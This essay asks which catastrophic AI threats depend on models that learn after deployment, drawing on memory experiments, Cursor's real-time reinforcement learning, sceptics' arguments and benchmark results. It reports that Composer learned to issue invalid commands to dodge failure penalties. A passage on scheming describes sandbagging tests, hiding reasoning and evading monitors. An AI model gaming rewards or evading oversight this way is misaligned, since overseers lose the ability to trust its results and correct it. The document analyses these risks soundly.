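# Which catastrophic AI threats require a model that learns on the job

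## What does it mean for an AI model to be frozen?

A frozen AI model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. They start out random. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves towards users. The developer then deploys the model, opening it to the public or to paying customers, and normally stops adjusting the weights. Telling a chatbot that its answer was excellent does not change its weights, as Transformer's early 2026 introduction to the subject, *Teaching AI to learn*, points out.

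Developers freeze models for several reasons. New training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about for more than 35 years. Malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's feedback. Freezing also makes safety testing manageable, because the model people use a month later is the same one that passed the tests.

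The limitation matters to the debate over catastrophic risk because some sceptics hold that a system unable to learn from experience cannot become a dangerous general agent. Whether they are right may well depend on the threat model, which is a specific account of who causes the harm, with what abilities, through which steps and against which defences. For example, a gang with little technical skill might use an AI agent to enter an unpatched hospital network and encrypt the patient records. Unlike "AI attacks a hospital", this is specific enough to ask which steps would require the agent to have learned something since its release.

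### One bug, four kinds of system

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. Companies build it into a system with an interface and often tools and storage. A system that can act in a digital environment, for example by running commands or editing files, is an agent. The context window is the text that the model can take in at once, including the user's request, any documents and the model's own earlier output. In early 2026, several models had windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words). Two million tokens is about as much text as 25 novels. Interactions in separate context windows count as separate sessions.

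*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses these terms to set out four levels, based on where a system keeps what it has learned. They range from a system that never adapts to one whose weights change. To see how the levels differ, suppose a company puts a coding agent in charge of its payroll software. On Monday the import of staff records crashes because one office writes its dates day-first and the program reads them month-first. On Friday the same bug appears in another part of the software.

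A system that is frozen in the strictest sense carries nothing over from one query to the next, even five minutes later, unless someone pastes it in. It may still fix the same date-format bug on both Monday and Friday, because its training text probably covers such bugs many times, but having fixed it on Monday can't make it any quicker on Friday. Hardly any agents work this way, because an agent doing a task with several steps needs to see the results of the earlier ones.

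In-context adaptation lets information build up within a session. On Monday the agent tries a repair, reads the error message, rules out the database and finds the faulty date code by noon. If the crash recurs that afternoon, the agent goes straight to that code. The context is lost when the session ends, so Friday's session starts from the same point as Monday's. The company could keep one session open all week if the work fit in the context window, but models tend to lose accuracy as their contexts grow long.

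With external memory, the agent finishes Monday by writing a note: when the staff import crashes on a date, check for day-first files before touching the database. Its weights don't change. On Friday the agent searches its notes and has the fix in minutes. This depends on whether the note was right, whether the agent thinks to look for it, and whether the note's wording fits a crash in another part of the program.

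If the weights change, Monday's work alters the network, so on Friday the agent is quicker to suspect the dates even in an empty session with no notes. The improvement might spread to related bugs that nobody wrote a note about. Damage can spread too, and Pacchiardi and colleagues point to cases in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave in unrelated areas. Changes to the weights are also harder to inspect than notes, because nobody can simply open the weights and read what the agent learned on Monday.

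After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, and its response to an input *x* is a random draw from the distribution *p*(· | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x*). In a strictly frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the response depends only on the input and chance. In-context adaptation adds the conversation so far to *z* until the session ends. External memory adds a store that persists across sessions. Changing the weights alters the part of *z* that the other two mechanisms leave fixed. A system can combine these mechanisms.

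Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it has none of these mechanisms, which is narrower than ordinary usage. Most people who call today's models frozen mean that the weights are fixed, and the word has that meaning from here on. A frozen model may therefore adapt within a session and keep notes. Whether it could cause a particular harm can depend on these abilities, so anyone making a claim either way has to say whether the model has them.

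The payroll agent could also do better on Friday because the developer released a new model on Wednesday, trained on many bugs of this sort. The agent would have learned nothing on the job, because the developer chose the data, ran the training, tested the result and replaced one frozen model with another. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new releases out of their levels, along with one-off fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) that a user orders, because neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. Retraining between releases may still matter a great deal to risk, and one can see a line of successor models as a kind of learning by the developer as a whole.

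### Fixed weights and fixed skills

A system with fixed weights can still gain skills, because what it can do also depends on the text and tools available to it. For example, once the payroll agent has the office's file specification, it can do something it couldn't do before.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent gains from notes it writes for itself, using 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a test for AI agents. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, while it looks up and changes records in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread across roughly 700 policy documents, which the agent has to search. The agent attempted each task four times, and it attempted all 97 once before repeating any.

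The main comparison used one frozen model, Mistral Large, in three set-ups. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next. The "experience" agent also had a memory store that started empty. After each conversation, it received only a pass-or-fail verdict and wrote itself a short rule, such as "when this happens, do that", or, after a failure, a warning about what to avoid. The "instruction" agent received the same kind of verdict, plus the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. In later conversations, both could search the rules they had written.

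The baseline agent passed 6.4% of its trials. Pass/fail feedback raised that to 10.3%, and corrections raised it to 17.0%. The gains appeared over repeated trials, as would be expected if the agent were learning. The three agents were statistically indistinguishable on the first trial, but by the fourth, the agent with corrections had gone from 9 tasks solved to 23, while the baseline stayed flat. Of the 84 tasks that the baseline agent never solved, the agent with corrections solved 22 at least once and the agent with pass/fail feedback solved 5. Tablan and colleagues repeated the comparison between baseline and corrections on a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and its pass rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. One model could also use rules stored by another. Mistral Large passed 28.9% of its trials when it read the store that Sonnet's agent had built, which was more than it passed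 with its own.

So the success rate changed without any change to the weights. It is less clear what kind of learning this was. Each correction contained the answer, and the agent then met the same task again with only the conversation varying. Tablan and colleagues reply that the store did more than cache answers, because its rules describe situations that the agent must recognise afresh, and because a different model could use them. That seems fair, but the first-trial scores are evidence against much broader learning. When the agent first attempted the last tasks, the store already held lessons from most of the others, but this made no measurable difference. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. The agents learned particular banking rules, but nothing here shows that they became better at banking in general. Each set-up also ran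 only once, the feedback was never wrong, as real feedback often is, and the memory system belongs to the researchers' own company.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes a test closer to what people ordinarily mean by practice. Leading models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game of wilderness exploration, and were allowed to take notes. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training (*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*). Over 30 playthroughs, Epoch AI found no improvement, and the models scored far below expert humans. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI now bans. These scores do not by themselves show that the model improved through practice.

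Feedback may be one reason for the gap between the banking and board game results. A correction gave the banking agent the fact it lacked, whereas a player who loses a long game has to work out which of many decisions lost it. More elaborate set-ups don't obviously help. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* runs systems through six sequences of related tasks, and the two highest-scoring of its twelve systems were models using plain in-context learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 that way and 0.185 inside the coding agent Claude Code, which also cost more to run. These scores don't settle how far context can substitute for changes to the weights.

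### What the deployed products do

The typical leading product in 2026 is a frozen model that can read stored notes. ChatGPT and Claude can both carry information from one session to another, and agents can read and edit files, including "skills", which are stored instructions for a type of task. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database, which the model consults much as it would a web link or an attached file. If Claude mentions a user's job from a conversation last month, it has looked the job up, because that conversation did not change its weights.

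At least one provider has gone further and updated a model's weights from use. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained Tab on its users' reactions by reinforcement learning (RL), a method that strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Each round of deploying a version and collecting data for the next took one and a half to two hours.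 The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, then applied a similar method to Composer, a more capable coding model. Their system gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and, if it passes, deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. The gains were modest. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The training at first discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer also learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

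Whether this is learning on the job or very fast retraining is partly a matter of definition. Composer is frozen between updates, and the company runs each update and can decline to release it. The signal is also so noisy that updates need large batches of data, so a single firm's payroll bug would probably have almost no effect on the model by Friday. Still, a programmer who used Composer on Monday could return on Friday to a model up to nineteen versions newer, each version shaped by what users did with the one before. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers release a new model only every few months and train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers. The premise that deployed models have fixed weights therefore describes the usual practice, but it was false of Composer over a period of days.

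Cursor's model Composer may still not be frozen. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the start of December. The accounts of Composer's training loop predate the renaming, so they show that a widely used coding product has used such a loop, but not whether SpaceX has kept it.

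## Why might missing on-the-job learning make AI less dangerous?

An AI agent that set out to do serious harm would run into things its training had not prepared it for. The target changes its passwords, a supplier asks an awkward question, or a method that worked in one country fails in the next. A person in that position learns from what went wrong and tries something else. Sceptics doubt that today's models can do this, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

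1. A dangerous AI agent would have to cope with novel situations.
2. Coping with novel situations requires learning quickly from a few examples.
3. Current models do not learn quickly once their training is over.
4. Making the models bigger, or training them on more data, will not change this.
5. So current AI methods will not produce dangerous agents.

Many sceptics argue that AI without fast learning will not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but they say little about danger. To conclude that such AI is less dangerous, one must also assume that only a general intelligence could cause a catastrophe. This assumption usually goes unstated, and it is doubtful. The WannaCry worm had no intelligence, yet it disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes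 a demanding test for AGI, but it treats an AI that could start a pandemic or wage cyberwar as something that might arrive before AGI.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Premise 3 has the best support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, describes many current systems as learning only in training or in context. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities worth ten points each, with 100 as the level of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's correction and applying it later without being prompted.

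This also lends some support to premise 4, since the total score more than doubled while memory storage stayed at zero. But it is some evidence against premise 2, because the score on tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which use unfamiliar problems that learned routines alone cannot solve, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. GPT-5 had become much better at handling unfamiliar problems without becoming any better at retaining what it learned. A sceptic can reply that GPT-5 still scored zero on the reasoning test that comes closest to learning from experience, in which the player has to work out a hidden sorting rule from a series of "right" and "wrong" verdicts.

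François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has changed his view on this question. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes him describing large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind today's chatbots, as stores of small programs. In his account, the model fetches the program that matches the prompt and runs it. Chollet thought such a system could reach any level of skill with the right training data but could not pick up a new skill on the fly. GPT-4o scored only 5% on his puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he now regards 2024 as a turning point, because newer systems adapt to a problem while they work on it, and a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 matched human scores. This is evidence against premise 3 on speed but not on retention, because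 the system doesn't have to remember anything from one puzzle to the next.

Premise 4 is popular among researchers. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, reports that around three quarters of AI experts do not expect AGI to come from scaling up LLMs. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in a May 2025 interview, partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, that reaching human-level AI by scaling alone was "just not going to happen".

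But LeCun's reasons differ from the argument about learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that planning in an unfamiliar situation requires a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A system with a good world model can predict the results of different sequences of actions and pick one that reaches its goal. He argues that a pure LLM can't do this, so developers must train it for every situation it may encounter. If he is right, a system with a good enough world model could plan its way through a new situation with its weights frozen, so it wouldn't need to learn on the job.

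Premise 4 could also be true without giving us much more time. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it isn't necessarily too far off to worry about. He relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about another *t* years. His figures fit the formula *x*/(*t* + *x*) for the chance of an equally big advance within the next *x* years. LLMs go back to the transformer, a network design from 2017, so *t* is 9 and the chance reaches 25% in three years. If AGI requires an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years.

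This estimate depends mostly on the choice of starting point. If AGI requires an advance as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early form of neural network, the same formula puts the 25% mark about 20 years away. The next big advance also might not supply fast learning. Still, Alexander's point is fair against anyone who treats "not with current methods" as if it meant "not for decades".

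### What counts as having a skill

Yarrow Bouchard makes the sceptical case most fully in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argues that a skill that cannot adapt is not a skill in the ordinary sense. When people call a professional good at the strategy video game StarCraft II, they assume that a bizarre new tactic might beat him for a few rounds but not for months. A high score on a fixed test is no evidence that a model could adapt in this way.

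Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. It first imitated human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has practiced 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total, and still finds that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players suspect that they learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. In a follow-up, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025), she adds that DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games but would be unable to play a 58th if given one.

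This argument applies even if a model's weights are not frozen. In a comment under the post, Bouchard explains that she was willing to assume AI systems could learn continually from new experience, but that they would learn so slowly, and generalise so badly, that it would not make them much more capable. Cursor's training loop for its coding model fits this picture quite well, since each update needed large batches of data from many users.

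Other parts of the post have held up less well. Bouchard asked why LLMs had never produced a correct and novel idea in any field, but AI produced mathematical proofs in 2026 that were both correct and novel. She also put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. A commenter from the Forecasting Research Institute replied that experts and superforecasters in its survey gave a median 23% chance to a scenario in which AI could compete with the best human minds by the end of 2030. That forecast does not conflict with most experts doubting that scaling is enough, because progress can come from other sources.

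Bouchard writes about AGI, so we have to infer what her argument implies for particular threats. She calls research one of the most changeable occupations and argues that a system that needs masses of data to adapt could not do it as people do. If she is right, such a system will not take over AI research from people. An AI takeover would also fail if people had time to study the system and respond, as would a long cyber campaign against a defender who adapts. Her argument is much weaker where the problem doesn't change, such as breaking into an unpatched network or making a nerve agent, whose chemistry is fixed.

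### The employee who never improves

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar view of current models by trying to use them in his work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours on tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rates the models about five out of ten at these jobs and says they did not improve, whereas his human editors became extremely good by noticing and remembering small things. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played. He estimates that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

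Developers can train a model for any task they think of, but Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that most jobs contain too many small tasks to train a model for each one. He recalls a dinner with a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each laboratory's slides.

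Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks the saxophone comparison underrates how much notes can help a model. A model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, use tools, and restart from the same state as often as the user likes. Mowshowitz also reprints a reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI and human learning differ in degree. In Greenblatt's view, people notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt adds that on most useful tasks, models are limited by something other than learning, such as getting confused partway through.

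Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about dates. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. In his reply, Kokotajlo gives even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI that codes better than any human to speed up the research. He pictures developers giving models further training on data that includes real work, every week at first and later every day. Cursor's five-hour training cycle already resembled this. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover how to build a human-like learner. Their disagreement about dates therefore depends largely on whether models that cannot learn on the job can work out how to make models that can.

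Patel still takes the danger from AI seriously. In his June essay, he calls a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 a "totally plausible outcome" and says that preparing for one makes sense. He also expects learning on the job to matter enormously once AI can do it. Copies of a model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, as if one AI were learning all the jobs at once. He thinks this might produce a superintelligence quite quickly, with no further advance in algorithms. He does expect some warning. By December he was predicting that early versions would be flawed, that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years, and that rival companies would soon copy each advance.

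If Patel is right about current models, the threats that depend on replacing workers are more distant. AI that cannot hold down a job will not push most people out of the economy or give a would-be autocrat a staff that never refuses orders. Fully automated AI research also looks distant. Crime is less affected, because an extortionist may need to breach only one network and does not need the consistently good work that an employer does.

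### Weak reasoning as a safeguard

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* (2026) makes a more explicit argument about safety. Crystallised intelligence consists of patterns already learned, and fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem. The post argues that LLMs have a good deal of the first and, for their level of skill, little of the second, though there is no sharp line between the two. Their progress at chess is one piece of evidence for some fluid intelligence, because they have become much better at it since 2023 even though the number of chess games in their basic training data probably changed little.

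The author argues that weak fluid intelligence would be "great news for alignment risk" while it lasted, because scheming probably depends on strong general reasoning. An AI is scheming when it secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. To hide a dangerous ability by deliberately failing a test, for example, a model would have to recognise the test, work out which answers to get wrong, and keep this reasoning out of its written notes and away from researchers who inspect its internal activity. It might also have to evade other AI systems monitoring its actions. Each of these safeguards presents a different problem, and the model has to get past all of them. If it can reason well only about familiar situations, it will probably fail to get past at least one.

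If AI can't learn on the job, a takeover by a deceptive model is much less likely. AI research would also advance more slowly than with AI that can, since developers might get an excellent team of assistants but not a senior researcher. For that case, the crystallized-intelligence post sketches a tenfold speed-up over years of gruelling effort. The lack of on-the-job learning offers far less protection against misuse, because a human criminal can supply the judgement that the model lacks. According to the post, AI is already superhuman in parts of cybersecurity, and advanced molecular design, where AI might make large gains, could be destabilising.

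The author is also far from sure that this is the case, and gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI progress compared with the median forecasts of Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Even if it does, the benefit might be temporary. If LLMs stall, companies have more reason to look for methods that learn from less data, and safety techniques designed for LLMs might not work on systems built with those methods. One commenter thinks this would make matters worse overall, because a sudden jump in ability would follow the lull. Another points out that learning during deployment would make weak fluid intelligence less of a handicap, because a model would no longer have to solve the same new problem repeatedly.

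### From "cannot learn" to "cannot destroy us"

Some sceptics argue that AI poses no catastrophic risk because it lacks certain abilities. In a 2024 press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, the University of Bath announced that LLMs cannot teach themselves anything new, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt had tested models on kinds of task the models had never come across. After thousands of experiments, they concluded that memory, command of language and the ability to follow examples in a prompt could explain the results. They found no sign that complex reasoning had emerged on its own.

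At most, this rules out danger from abilities that nobody predicted, such as planning a takeover. Known abilities can also be dangerous, and the team accepted that people could use LLMs for fraud and fake news. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, made a weaker claim than the one in the headline: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The University of Bath also called it highly unlikely that these models would gain complex reasoning skills, but within weeks OpenAI had released o1, which reasons at length before it answers.

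LeCun has been blunter. TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* reports that he dismissed the fears because LLMs lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. An AI lacking all four could hardly seize control of anything. But his conclusion depends on all four, and frozen weights account only for the missing memory. And a person who uses an AI model as an adviser can provide the other three.

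In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) listed ways humanity might die out, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and found no way a language model could cause any of them. He argued that no sensible person would let a chatbot's text launch missiles or steer robots, and that any weapons instructions a chatbot gave would come from published sources that a determined terrorist could find with a search engine. He worried little about persuasion because cults and despots already talk people into terrible things, and he thought a rogue chatbot's first lies would put everyone on guard.

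Smith's argument was that LLMs could only talk, which has little to do with learning. If LLMs could still only talk, his argument would apply to nearly every threat, including weapons advice and persuasion. But he was asking whether humanity would survive, so nothing he wrote rules out an attack that kills a million people. He accepted that a chatbot might help terrorists find their answers twice as fast, and thought this made no difference to existential risk.

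Smith has since changed his mind. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Smith, 2026), he writes that he was probably right about the models of early 2023 but overlooked that computer code is also a language. Models that write and run code can act, and he now worries that they could disable the software in farm machinery and cause mass starvation. He still thinks a robot uprising is some way off, because AI needs people to do its physical work and would need changes such as "long memory" before it could survive without them. In his view, then, an AI takeover depends partly on an ability that frozen models lack.

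Smith's greatest fear is now a terrorist who gets past a model's safeguards, has it design a set of deadly viruses, and uses it to hack automated laboratories that can make them. The terrorist already has the motive and needs only the model's skill, possibly for a single session, so long-term memory hardly matters. Smith admits he does not know whether this is possible. GPT-5.2's answer, when he described the scenario to it, was that AI does not yet remove the need to test new viruses by experiment. Somebody has to learn from the experiments that fail, so the sceptical argument could still apply at that stage.

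## Which tasks can a frozen model not do?

Tests can show what current frozen models fail at, but the next release often passes them. A lasting limit would have to come from the way the models work. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, proposed one in March 2026. He argued that a frozen LLM can use concepts that its training covered, but cannot absorb a large body of new, interlocking concepts from its context window, however long the window is. The newsletter Understanding AI had suggested something similar soon after OpenAI released o1. Byrnes warned readers against concluding that LLMs are dumb or could never become superintelligent.

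### Linear algebra from the context window

Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that turn one vector into another). Byrnes imagines a developer who removes every trace of it from the training text, trains an LLM on what is left, and then puts many linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

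His reasoning starts from how an LLM writes, which is one token at a time. For each token it makes a forward pass, in which information goes through the network's layers once, in a fixed order. Each layer can use what lower layers computed about the earlier text, but not what higher layers computed. The pass's serial depth, meaning the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before, is therefore only about *L* in a network with *L* layers.

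Concepts in linear algebra build on one another in long chains. An eigenvector of a matrix *A*, for example, is a nonzero vector *v* that the matrix only rescales, so that *Av* = *λv* for some number *λ*. A reader can't understand this without knowing how to multiply a vector by a matrix, which requires knowing what a matrix is. An ordinary LLM already has these concepts in its weights. The model in the thought experiment would have to work them out, starting from the most basic, during a single pass, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. On the next pass it would have to start again "with fresh eyes", because its weights would be the same as before.

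A human student gets through the same textbooks because reading them changes her brain. After a few weeks, sentences that were gibberish describe familiar ideas, and she can use them to understand the next ones. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back to herself on the first day wouldn't help much, because she would still have to spend weeks learning the concepts.

### Can written reasoning carry the load?

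One commenter, Alex, replied that an LLM can spread its thinking over many passes. Whatever it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the lowest layers can use a conclusion that the top layers reached in the previous pass. After *T* tokens, a model with *L* layers can have done a chain of up to about *T* × *L* sequential steps. It could work out what a matrix is, write itself a clear explanation, and build on that explanation later. Alex thinks the stored results of reading such text could serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

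Byrnes answers that the model's reasoning only adds text to the context window, and each new pass still has to make sense of that text with the same number of layers. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never encountered matrices, the model can't write such a textbook for itself. He accepts that an LLM could in principle carry out any computation line by line without understanding it, but he doesn't think this is realistic.

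The disagreement is therefore about whether any text could make a deep new concept usable within one forward pass. Alex thinks this is plausible for models in the near future. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several, and notice when one isn't working. Alex concedes that current models are bad at this and that the process could be extremely inefficient. Neither side has a proof. The network's serial depth is limited, but nobody in the exchange measured how many layers a new concept uses once the model has a good explanation of it.

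Research on in-context adaptation blurs the line between text and weights, though it doesn't settle the matter. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding context can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, and that its input is the vector *a* without the context and *a*′ with it. Then

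*Wa*′ = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖².

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* confirms this, because *a*<sup>T</sup>*a* cancels ‖*a*‖² and leaves *W*(*a*′ − *a*), exactly the difference that the context makes. So the network behaves as if the textbook had temporarily changed its weights. But the change is very simple (Δ*W* has rank one) and disappears with the context. It also adds no layers, so Byrnes's point about serial depth still holds.

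*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of a textbook full of undefined words. It describes transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles in which symbols change meaning from one puzzle to the next, so a model can work out what a symbol stands for only from how it combines with the others. The models reached near-perfect accuracy. But they had been trained on puzzles of this kind, so the method of decoding was already in their weights and only the meanings were new.

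Byrnes doubts that training could also teach a frozen model to learn in a more general way. If an LLM were trained on the full record of a game-playing program improving at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds, and then frozen, it might play very well. But Byrnes predicts that it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original program might, because the program changes its weights as it plays and the LLM could imitate only a few such changes. A commenter pointed him to papers in which frozen models seemed to do better than this, but later admitted misreading a key graph. Byrnes says he has yet to see such a model find a strategy never used by the program it was trained to imitate.

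### Models that never saw the material

Nobody has trained a leading model without linear algebra, but two groups of researchers have run similar experiments with smaller models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931, so its training text contained almost nothing about digital computers. They showed it and several smaller models a few Python programs, then gave each a standard programming test with 100 attempts at each problem.

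The models did far worse than otherwise identical ones trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

Byrnes would expect this result, but the test differs somewhat from his experiment because the model got examples of programs rather than a textbook explaining them. Much of its training text also came from poor scans, and Levine and colleagues found that such text greatly reduces how much a model learns. Some later material got into the training data, including facts about Roosevelt's New Deal, but that can't explain why the model was so bad at Python.

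*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It filtered a large collection of educational web pages to keep only what an American child would meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on the result. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model replied that it was a cat with two faces. A control model with the same design was trained on unfiltered text.

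The two models performed about equally well on mathematics up to fifth grade. On eighth-grade problems, the restricted model solved fewer than half as many as the control, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues tried three model sizes. Larger models did better within the curriculum and slightly better just beyond it, but hardly any better on eighth-grade material. Giving the restricted model examples in its context window didn't raise its abilities beyond the curriculum.

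That last result supports Byrnes. But Li and colleagues also trained the model further, which changes its weights, and it improved only modestly on the harder material. It made no difference whether the problems used in reinforcement learning came from inside or outside the curriculum. So frozen weights don't fully explain the model's difficulty. It may have needed far more training on the new material, or a broader foundation to begin with. Both experiments also used models much weaker than the leading ones, so they are weak evidence on whether a strong reasoning model could teach itself through its own writing, as Alex suggests.

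Evidence from stronger models is harder to interpret. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research problems taken from 30 scientific papers. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. They may have struggled with new ideas, as *InquiTree* concludes, or done well on the older papers partly because they remembered them. Thirty papers is also a small sample to split into old and new.

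### Learning the rules of a new game

The best evidence on whether frozen models can learn something unfamiliar comes from ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles. It uses turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. Leading models scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*.

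The models struggled partly because they lost their earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two settings that let GPT-5.6 keep this reasoning and condense it as the conversation grew long. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

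GPT-6 Astra did better still in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When the set-up also preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a special set-up. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

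Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between the two scores to the software around the model. That is a fair objection to a comparison between models, but it matters less here because the software preserved what Astra had worked out without giving it instructions on how to play. Anyone who uses a frozen model for serious purposes can add software that does this.

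So a frozen model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. This refutes the broad claim that such models cannot learn anything new after training, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, because the designers built the games from basic ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and numbers. The rules are new, but players don't have to master one unfamiliar concept to understand the next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of LLMs, was impressed by how the model represented the games, but thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world. Epoch AI's board game test showed that learning isn't guaranteed even in games.

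### New proofs from old concepts

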